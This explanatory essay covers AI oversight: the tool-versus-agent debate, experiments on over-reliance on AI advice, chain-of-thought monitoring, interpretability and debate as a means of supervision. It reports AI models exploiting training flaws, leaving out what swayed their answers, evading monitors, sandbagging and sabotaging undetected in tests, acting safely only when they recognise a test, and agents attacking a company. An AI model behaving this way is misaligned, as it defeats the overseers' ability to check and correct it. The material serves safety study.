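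Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know in advance that 100 such people would miss something, since human wishes are complicated but not infinitely so. A contributor to the thread *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1* answered more simply that not trying to build a Friendly AI would be even worse. If a careful project fails nine times in ten and a careless one fails almost every time, people should prefer the careful one. Karnofsky's objection therefore matters only if there is a third option.

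### Tools and agents

His third option was an AI that works like Google Maps, which compares possible routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings and get another route.

Karnofsky called such a program a "tool" and contrasted it with an "agent". Both first calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool shows the user the action, its other probable effects and the other actions that scored well. Since a tool has no aim of its own, Karnofsky saw no reason for it to trick anyone, though it might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first. If it needed more data, it could recommend collecting them and explain why.

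He also thought a tool could help people develop a theory of Friendliness. Before giving an agent a goal, they could ask the tool what an agent with that goal would do. The tool's answers would supply some of the feedback he found missing from the institute's plan, but they would be predictions that people would still have to check.

### Plans too complicated to follow

Yudkowsky replied later in 2012 that much of the difficulty is hidden in the step of showing the plan to the user. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and a player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to work out for themselves that the protein will fold into the right shape. Showing people such a plan for approval does not make it safe, because they cannot tell what it will do. If there were time,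 a laboratory could at least make the protein and test it.

Designers could require the AI to give explanations that people understand, but they would then need a rule for choosing among possible explanations. If the AI prefers whichever explanation leads to the best result, it may choose a false one. Requiring accuracy would not remove the danger. Yudkowsky borrowed a reader's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI tells him that he will soon die whatever he does, because it predicts that he will then take his own life, which would end the disease at no cost.

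The user also sees only the options the AI considered. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps cannot examine every route, and a planner for harder problems would have to skip nearly all the possibilities. A user who compares five plans on a screen cannot tell from them whether the search missed a better one.

Karnofsky answered that programmers had often made complicated software understandable by designing good displays. The two men discussed the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how viewers would rate films. Yudkowsky noted that the winning entry combined 107 algorithms, which made its predictions hard to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its builders still had good ways to see why it recommended what it did. Both could be right, but the builders could also compare its predictions with viewers' actual ratings, while someone who must approve an irreversible plan has no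 comparable results to check beforehand.

Yudkowsky accepted that a planning tool might turn out to be the best design, but denied that it was the obvious one. He thought building it safely would require the same specialists as building a Friendly agent.

### An AI that answers questions

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then all at Oxford, examined a similar design in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). Their "Oracle AI" acts in the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Karnofsky objected that they seemed to assume an agent with goals of its own, whereas his tool would have none.

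With either design, people can choose questions whose answers they know how to check. A company that wants a better battery can ask for a recipe, make ten batteries and measure them. It does not have to ask the AI whether to rebuild all its factories. This makes the AI safer to use, but leaves the questions whose answers are hardest to check unanswered.

When people do ask such questions, limiting the AI to answers does not make the answers true. Even a good record of forecasts can mislead if the AI's goal is to be accurate, because a forecast can cause the event it predicts. Suppose the AI announces that a bank will fail on Friday. Depositors hear this and withdraw their money, and the bank fails that day. Anyone who compared the forecast with the outcome would count it as a success.

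### When a right to refuse helps

A driver who rejects a Google Maps route may lose ten minutes, and if she follows a bad one, she will probably notice the same afternoon. Her right to refuse protects her because refusing does little harm and she can often recognise bad advice. A ship's captain in a storm has the same right when his navigation system recommends a strange course, but keeping to the old course may wreck the ship.

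People also have to be selective about which advice they refuse. If they reject half of all good advice and half of all bad advice, they follow less advice, but the same proportion of the advice they follow is bad. Under the definition used in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), people rely on an AI appropriately if they can distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act on the distinction. Experimenters can measure this by giving people an AI that is sometimes wrong.

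### Wrong advice under a time limit

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the experimenters had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others.

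In the experiment on time pressure, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had no limit. They used the chatbot on about half the puzzles. When it was wrong, the people who had consulted it followed its advice 74.6% of the time without a time limit and 72.3% with one. Both groups were bad at distinguishing right advice from wrong, and Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that time pressure changed how well they did so.

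Time pressure made people worse at solving the puzzles. On one puzzle they had to do without the chatbot, 46.9% of the unhurried group and 32.6% of the hurried group were right. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on the puzzles it got wrong was 20.4% without time pressure and 12.1% with it. Slow answers may explain part of these differences, since Shaw and Nave counted a puzzle as wrong if time ran out.

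Another experiment, with 450 people and no time limit, tested a possible remedy. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. The last column below assumes that half of the advice people received was right, and shows what share of the advice they followed would then be right.

| Condition in Shaw and Nave's experiments | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Share of followed advice that is right |
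|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 52% |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | 48% |
| No pay for accuracy or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 52% |
| Pay for accuracy and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 62% |

Without feedback, the right to refuse barely improved the advice people acted on. Pay and feedback together helped, though the experiment cannot show which mattered more, and people still followed most of the wrong advice.

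These figures overstate the chatbot's influence, because some people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Shaw and Nave's first experiment, with 359 people and no time limit, gives a better measure of the harm. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so wrong advice lowered their score by about 14 percentage points. People with a chatbot were also more confident in their answers than people without one, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

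### Whether experts do better

Puzzle-solvers recruited by a university or online have little at stake and no special training. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, most of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimates shown to them. In both rounds, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

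The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But Rosbach and colleagues also found that in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert first put an image on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing, and then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened equally often with and without the countdown. The AI corrected an expert's mistake about the threshold in only 29 assessments.

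The 7% is not comparable with the puzzle figures because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. Some of the 38 reversals may also be ordinary inconsistency between estimates made two weeks apart.

The countdown increased the experts' reliance on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. When they reversed a correct judgement, their new estimate was off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Each of these average errors comes from only 19 cases.

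Other experiments give little reason to expect expertise, caution or extra time to solve the problem. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw only the AI's verdict were wrong on 66% of the items the AI got wrong, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more to lose took longer to decide, and there was weak evidence that they deferred more to wrong advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes an earlier experiment in which people accepted AI recommendations more often when they had more time.

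### From tools to agents

Companies now sell their leading AI systems as agents that write and run programs, use websites and work through long tasks. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2012 that most software already acted without asking for approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without consulting the driver, and trading programs buy shares within microseconds, because the delay in waiting for a person would outweigh the benefit of the person's judgement.

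Karnofsky was partly right about how the technology would develop. For several years, language models could answer questions on a wide range of subjects while doing very little on their own, so a system could have general ability without behaving like an agent. He was also right that developers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out. But this separation also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent, which developers did by connecting a model's text to programs that carry out the instructions in it.

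Defenders of tools can answer that sales show what customers want, which may not be what is safe. Karnofsky had already considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He argued that anyone reckless enough to do this would probably not wait for a theory of Friendliness either, so the world would need security measures to stop them. That is a fair reply to Yudkowsky's institute, but it means the tool proposal also depends on controlling people who prefer agents.

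Users can also set many agents to ask permission before each action, which restores the tool's display. An employee who approves 400 actions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, if she does nothing else. She may be judging advice under much the same conditions as the people who had 30 seconds per puzzle.

### Refusing within thirty days

The governments in the thirty-day example have most of what Karnofsky wanted. The AI has shown them its theory and its plan, and they can ask for alternatives. But if the theory is right and they refuse the plan, the climate system will collapse.

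The governments have weeks and teams of scientists, which the people in the experiments did not. But many of those people could have solved the puzzles unaided, while the governments' scientists need two years to check the theory. Suppose the theory has a 90% chance of being right before review, and the governments' advisers are as selective as the people who received pay and feedback. Their approval would raise the probability to 93.5%. If the possible loss is 999 times the gain, the probability must be above 99.9%. To raise it that far, advisers who approved every correct theory would have to approve fewer than one in 111 wrong theories.

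The governments could use the AI to get better evidence by asking what its theory predicts about ocean temperatures or winds over the next three weeks, then measuring them. Suppose each prediction has a 90% chance of coming true if the theory is right and a 50% chance if it is wrong. Nine independent successes in a row would then raise the probability that the theory is right from 90% to above 99.9%. But a theory that is wrong about the collapse may still be good at short-range forecasts. If its predictions would come true 85% of the time even when it is wrong about the collapse, the governments would need 83 successes in a row to pass 99.9%. Their own scientists should choose what to predict, because an AI trying to get the plan approved could offer forecasts it knew would come true whether or not the theory was right.

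## Reading the AI's written reasoning

People can judge a recommendation better if they can see how the AI arrived at it. Many current language models seem to make this possible. Before answering a hard question, the model writes a chain of thought, a text for its own use in which it tries out ideas and works towards an answer. To multiply 17 by 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and add the two to get 408.

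In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed that part of an AI should keep a readable summary of its thoughts. Chains of thought provide a similar record, but only as a by-product of having models write out their steps, which helps them solve more problems.

The best-known case for preserving that record is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), written by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and several other organisations. It recommended that developers use automated monitors to read chains of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. Models that exploited a flaw in their training or followed malicious instructions on a website had often written down what they were doing, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack".

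### Why hard problems leave a written trace

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the calculation passes through a fixed series of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it into the text, which the network reads before producing the next token. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, must therefore pass through the text at some point, much as a person multiplying two ten-digit numbers needs paper to keep track of intermediate results.

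Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from habit. A model may write out its reasoning on an easy question, but it could stop doing so and still be able to answer. On hard questions it has to write some of its reasoning out. People can usually read this text because the model first learned language from human writing. Developers also tend to reward these models only for their final answers, so training puts less pressure on the chain of thought than on the answer to look acceptable.

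A model's written reasoning could become harder to monitor. Heavy training on final answers might make the text drift away from ordinary language, and training the chain of thought to look harmless might teach the model to leave things out. New designs might also let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked developers to measure how well monitors can read each model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to release. For example, if training makes a model's reasoning less readable, its developers could go back to an earlier version.

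Korbak and colleagues did not claim that reading the text makes a model safe. The argument from necessity shows that some of the reasoning behind a hard task appears in the text, but the incriminating part might still stay inside the network. Some harmful actions also need very little reasoning.

### Two questions about the text

Researchers call a model's written reasoning "faithful" if it reports what actually led the model to its answer. Faithful reasoning can still be wrong. An astronomer in 1500 could have accurately recorded every step he took to calculate the position of Mars, even though he based the calculation on the false theory that the planets circle the Earth.

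An AI's written reasoning can help a monitor catch misbehaviour even when it isn't faithful. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can detect a specified behaviour from the available reasoning. A dishonest accountant's diary may give false reasons for everything he does and still mention a second set of books. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), monitorability depends partly on whether people can follow the text and how much of the relevant reasoning it covers.

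Most experiments have tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer, partly because this is easier to test than whether the reasoning is correct. Researchers can plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it, but only someone who knows the subject can check whether an argument is correct.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). In another experiment, models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

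Young extended the test to 12 models released for anyone to run. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the answer as influenced. Another AI, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought included an acknowledgment that the answer depended on the hint. The table gives the results for the five hints that consisted of added text, which produced 10,276 influenced answers.

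| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A label attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic marking system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

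The models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Model size explained almost none of the difference. The models were least likely to mention the hints that most resembled ordinary social pressure. This is a problem for an AI that advises governments, because its users will have earlier commitments and eminent experts that could exert similar pressure.

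These percentages depend heavily on the judge. A second procedure, which combined a keyword search with a panel of three other AIs, put the overall rate at 82.6%. It ranked Qwen3.5-27B first of the twelve models, at 98.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4 ranked it seventh, at 68.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost double Anthropic's figure, and Young thinks his more explicit hints and looser standard of acknowledgement may account for part of the gap. Models in all the experiments often left out what had changed their answers, but the results do not establish a rate that can be applied to a new model.

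In a companion paper based on the same data, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared the chain of thought with the answer that users see. Words related to the hint appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of influenced cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who reads only the final answer will therefore often miss signs of the hint's influence. But the keyword search probably overstates how much the chain of thought reveals. One of the keywords was "consistent", which a model might use to describe a chemical formula without referring to any hint.

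Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. So a model's written reasoning may include a suspicious influence and omit an ordinary one, though a reader would need both to reconstruct the argument.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

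A chain of thought can also continue after the model's answer is in effect fixed. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped two large models at many points in their reasoning and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They used a probe, a small program trained to recognise the final answer from the network's internal activity. They also made the model answer immediately, and had another AI predict the answer from the text so far.

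On fairly easy questions that mainly required recall, the probe and the forced answers were quite accurate from the beginning, long before the reader could predict the answer from the text. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster the reader's accuracy rose than the probe's, since a large difference suggests that the model had already decided on its answer before the text revealed it. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference fell from 0.417 on the easy questions to 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227.

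This broadly supports the argument from necessity. The written steps mattered more on hard questions, and models changed course in writing almost only in answers where the probe also registered a large shift. However, how hard a question is depends on the model, and larger versions of DeepSeek-R1 tended to settle on their answers earlier than smaller ones. A more capable AI may therefore need to write less about the problems that people find hardest to check.

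### Correct answers with bad steps

Even a correct answer proves little about whether the reasoning is right. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes chains of thought that contained a plainly illogical step and did not acknowledge it. The researchers had models assess their own earlier reasoning in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a clearly illogical step in all 13 of its answers where people had confirmed one, and the researchers took such results as a sign that the strongest models are aware of these errors.

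But the model also reported such a step in 40 of its 56 other answers. Someone who relied on its reports would have had to read 53 answers to find 13 with confirmed errors. That is only a little less work than reading all 69, and the person would still have to recognise the errors unaided. A reader can spot a gap in a familiar kind of argument fairly easily, but if the argument rests on a new theory, she may not be able to tell a gap from a step she has not learned to follow.

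### GPT-6 Astra

Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that readable reasoning might not last. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely available model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it writes there. Forkast, a trade news site, reported that Astra scored 60.9% for such control, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

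Even if Astra writes less, that alone cannot explain the fall in monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a finding from OpenAI's technical report on the model that monitorability was significantly lower at most lengths of output.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra could deliberately do badly without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and concluded that the risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

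Astra may well be both better behaved and harder to monitor. But if the monitors that raised those flags relied on chains of thought, some of the improvement could come from Astra writing less that would trigger them. Evidence from its actions is more useful here. OpenAI says the results show the need for methods that do not depend on the chain of thought.

The cause of the decrease is uncertain. More capable models may need fewer written steps. Another possible cause is a looped design, which Astra reportedly uses. A looped model passes its calculation through the same layers several times before it writes each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) call Astra's use of this design speculation in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. They tested the general idea on small open models.

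Researchers gave AI models questions that included the correct answer as a user's guess, told them not to mention the guess, and had another AI check whether their written reasoning revealed its influence. Raising the number of loops from four to eight in one model lowered its monitorability score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. On five of the eight tasks, however, extra loops made little consistent difference, and looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. The model with the large drop has only 1.4 billion adjustable numbers, so its result is weak evidence about Astra.

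Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra's reasoning than about the precedent Astra sets. If looped models sell well, other companies may copy the design and extend it until people can no longer read the reasoning at all. A company that kept to readable designs could then fall behind, which is the competitive pressure that Yudkowsky and colleagues described in 2010.

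### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity directly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a tool for this called the Jacobian lens. At each layer, the network's state is a long list of numbers. The lens estimates how a small change in that list would affect the words the model writes, now or later, and averages this effect over a thousand sample texts to produce a table of numbers. When the model reads something new, the researchers multiply its state by this table and convert the result into a ranked list of words. These are the words that the state generally makes the model more likely to write, even if none of them appears in its answer.

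In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote the numbers, while the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done". In other cases, the lens showed that a model had noticed a bug in a program or had recognised suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

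The most important finding for checking an AI is that a model's good behaviour in a safety test can depend partly on recognising the test. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens while a model was being tested. When the researchers removed the corresponding activity, the model could behave harmfully in ways it otherwise had not. Nobody could have discovered this dependence from the model's behaviour alone.

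Reading a model's internal activity adds most where its written text may be incomplete, but the lens is incomplete too. It shows only concepts that correspond to single tokens in the model's vocabulary, its results are mostly unintelligible in the first third of the network, and it cannot show most of the model's processing. The researchers found that when they suppressed the part of a model's activity that the lens reads, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. This is some reason to think the lens captures much of what matters on hard problems. But it gives a list of words without the reasoning that connects them, so a reader who sees "bias" still has to find out whether the model is biased, is writing about bias or has noticed bias in somebody else.

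Training could also affect what the readings mean. Gurnee and colleagues improved a model's behaviour by training it to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "honest" appeared in the lens even without an interruption. Removing the activity behind those words largely undid the improvement, so the words reflected something that affected the model's behaviour. But if developers trained models specifically to produce reassuring readings, those readings would be weaker evidence, just as a chain of thought is after training to look harmless.

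### More text than anyone can read

Readable reasoning is of little use if nobody reads it in time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files from the evening of 8 July to the end of 13 July. That is an average of about one every six seconds. Roughly 700 of the agents took part in the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI says it identified its agents as the likely source on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

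Three investigators later spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. At one minute per item, the three would have needed about 49 working days just to read the messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts with complete chains of thought, many several million tokens long. Even if the average transcript were only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read each one and more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

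METR therefore left most of the reading to AI agents, which cost about $400,000 in computing. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand. The investigators caught several errors and expected that others remained. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also produced at least 122 of the transcripts they were examining. METR saw no specific case of lying, but was not confident that it would have detected one.

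The investigators still learned far more in six days than they could have learned alone, but they were studying an attack that had already happened. Stopping it would have required picking out the important messages within hours, and only an automated monitor could read that fast. OpenAI now runs such monitors whenever customers use Astra to operate other software, so people depend on the monitors to select what they see.

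### The written reasoning behind the climate theory

The governments in the thirty-day example could ask for the AI's chain of thought as well as its finished theory. Suppose it runs to 100 million words. A scientist who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day can cover 3.6 million words in thirty days, so 28 scientists could read the whole text before the deadline, but each would have read less than 4% of it. If the AI defined a quantity one way in one scientist's share and used it differently in another's, both scientists might miss the inconsistency because their own pages made sense.

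The governments might also find decisive evidence, such as a statement that the AI chose thirty days because a longer period would allow too much scrutiny. They would then know not to trust the deadline. Finding no such statement would be less informative. Suppose they begin with a 10% suspicion that the AI adjusted the deadline to get its plan approved. If the text would reveal this 70% of the time, roughly the average in Young's experiment, finding no sign of it lowers the suspicion to about 3%. If the AI can control its chain of thought well enough that the text would reveal the adjustment only 10% of the time, the suspicion stays at about 9%. Internal readings could lower it further, provided that they do not miss the same cases as the text.

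Even if the text were perfectly faithful, the scientists would still have to check the theory, but they could use the text to decide where to look first. It might show that the AI set aside ocean measurements from before 1990 because they did not fit, or tried four models of cloud formation and kept the one that predicted a collapse. The scientists could examine a choice like that within the month, and that might be enough to refute the theory. If the choice were sound, they would still have most of the two-year check ahead of them.

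The governments could also have prepared for this by choosing an AI with readable reasoning before the emergency, as Korbak and colleagues recommended to developers. They might have had to accept a less capable AI, which might never have found the theory. That would be a serious loss if the theory is true, but a benefit if it is false and the governments would otherwise have acted on it.

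## Having AIs argue in front of a human judge

Scientists who each read a small share of the AI's reasoning could miss an inconsistency between two shares. A second AI that read the whole text could show both passages to one scientist, who might confirm the inconsistency in minutes. Researchers call methods like this scalable oversight. They let people judge work they could not judge unaided, usually with help from AI. In amplification, AI helpers answer parts of a question and a person puts the answers together. In debate, two AIs argue about an answer until they reach a point a person can check.

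### Splitting a question among helpers

Suppose an official has to decide whether a city can evacuate within six hours. She cannot answer that directly, but she can ask copies of an AI how many cars the residents would use and how many cars the roads can carry in an hour. If the answers are 80,000 and 16,000, the evacuation takes five hours. Developers then train the AI to give the answer she reached with its help. In the next round, she can ask the improved AI about whole cities and combine its answers into a plan for a coastline.

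Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei called this procedure iterated amplification and tested it on algorithmic tasks in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simplest version, in which developers repeatedly train a model to imitate a person who has access to that same model.

If every question splits into ten, six rounds produce a million small questions, far more than the official could ask herself. But each answer depends on the ones below it. If one helper forgot that a bridge was closed, the roads might actually carry only 12,000 cars an hour, and the evacuation would take almost seven hours. The final answer would not reveal the mistake. Debate adds an AI that is rewarded for finding such mistakes.

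### The rules of a debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game for two AIs and a human judge. Both AIs see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then the judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. The AIs choose what to defend and may give the same answer, so the rules do not force either to lie.

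"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where the judge should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. The first AI replies that her passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge would have decided too early if she had stopped after the passport remark, but she never has to compare everything about Alaska with everything about Bali.

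The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as a claim to test for each kind of question.

Debate was proposed mainly as a way to train AI. The judge's verdicts serve as rewards, and an AI that has learned that honest answers win can later answer without a debate. Debate would then take up none of the thirty days, but the governments would have to trust that what the AI learned in training carries over to a new theory of the climate. They could also hold a debate about the theory itself, in which case the length of the debate would matter.

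### Finding one wrong figure

A simple addition shows how a debate can narrow. Suppose an AI called Alice claims that payments of 3, 5, 2, 7, 4, 1, 6 and 8 add up to 37. The true total is 36, and a second AI, Bob, disputes her answer.

1. Alice has to split her total. She claims that the first four payments come to 17 and the last four to 20. The judge checks only that 17 and 20 make 37. Bob disputes the 20, which should be 19.
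2. Alice splits the 20 into 5 and 15, and the judge checks that these make 20. Bob disputes the 15, which should be 14.
3. Alice claims that the last two payments are 6 and 9. Bob disputes the 9.
4. The judge looks up the last payment, finds that it is 8, and declares Bob the winner.

Alice can choose which part of the total to misstate, but she has to misstate at least one, because true parts would not add up to a false total. If her total had been right, she could have split it into true parts every time, and Bob would have lost when the judge looked up the payment.

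The judge saves little time on eight payments, but doubling the list adds only one round. A list of 1,048,576 payments needs 20 rounds and one look-up. If each takes a minute, the judge finishes in 21 minutes. Checking every payment at the same speed would take almost nine years of full-time work. Irving and colleagues describe the same method for a long simulation. Alice states the result at the halfway point, Bob chooses the half he thinks is wrong, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step.

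Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured how little a judge needs to read. In one of their methods, each step of a calculation turns two bits (zeros or ones) into one. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to a step whose result does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of the disputed step, the result Alice gave for it and its two inputs. For a calculation with *s* steps, this is about log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or 23 bits for 1,048,576 steps and about 43 for a trillion.

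These figures count only the judge's reading. Alice still has to do the whole calculation, and Bob has to know where it goes wrong.

### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues used the theory of computation to show which questions such a judge could settle. Let *H* be the judge, treated as a procedure that reads a question *q* and some statements and quickly returns yes or no. If a single AI argues for yes, it succeeds when some statement *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) a yes. The judge can then settle only questions for which a yes can be checked quickly, as when someone produces the prime factors of a number. If a second AI, Bob, argues against the first, Alice, then Alice has to find an *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) is a yes whatever reply *y* Bob makes. Each further exchange requires another statement from Alice that works against every possible reply.

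If debates can run moderately longer for longer questions, two perfect debaters can settle every question in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One of them is whether the first player can force a win at Go when the number of turns is limited. Nobody could examine all the possible games, but if two perfect players play one game, a beginner can count the score and learn the answer.

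The result assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move, and that the judge applies a fixed rule without tiring or being fooled. It also assumes the question has a definite answer and every dispute ends in something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect practical AI to solve every problem in PSPACE.

The halving method also fails for simulations that involve chance. Alice could choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the whole sequence is extremely unlikely, like a coin landing heads a thousand times in a row. A climate simulation with random weather would be open to this trick.

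Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest AI and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The liar had to name its false digit in advance, and without that rule the honest AI won only 74.4% of the time. The liar also had to show real pixels, whereas a debater arguing about a theory can invent evidence, and the judge will notice only if the opponent exposes it.

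### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers found rules against most of them. For example, a debater could use a vague word and later choose whichever meaning helped. With AI debaters, the opponent could question a saved copy of the debater that had used the word. The copy would not know which part of the argument was now in dispute, so it could not adjust its answer to fit.

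They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side knew how to locate. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater uses a reliable test to show that the number is not prime. The dishonest one claims that it is prime, because it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X* other than itself. One of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to find the factors to know which, and that is practically impossible. If he guesses which range contains a factor, his opponent divides that range again, and almost every small range the judge examines contains no factor.

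Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular trick would work, because the judge could learn that finding factors is hard and that the proof behind the test is much easier to check. They could not find a similar warning sign in the physics debates. They describe a general recipe for defending a false answer. The debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if his answer were right and has about an even chance of being true anyway. He argues for it, then repeats the process. After ten rounds he has about five false claims to build on, and he does not need to know which ones are false.

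Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding the false one. The honest opponent can say only that there must be a flaw somewhere, and a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. In both cases, the judge almost always finds no error in the steps they check, and the debaters disagree about whether to trust the rest.

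Barnes and Christiano concluded that they had been too optimistic in hoping to verify arguments of any length. They thought people could trust an argument only if it was short enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold unless many of its steps were wrong. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by such arguments, and that amplification might have the same weakness. In amplification, a person who splits a question into parts for helpers may not notice when the helpers cannot answer those parts reliably.

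### Writing everything down

One remedy is to require the AI that makes a claim to write out the full argument for it in steps that a person could judge. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates with this requirement, in which an honest AI needs only a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with vastly more. The opponent can check every step, so it can find any flaw without having to solve an impossible problem, and the person still has to judge only what the two AIs dispute.

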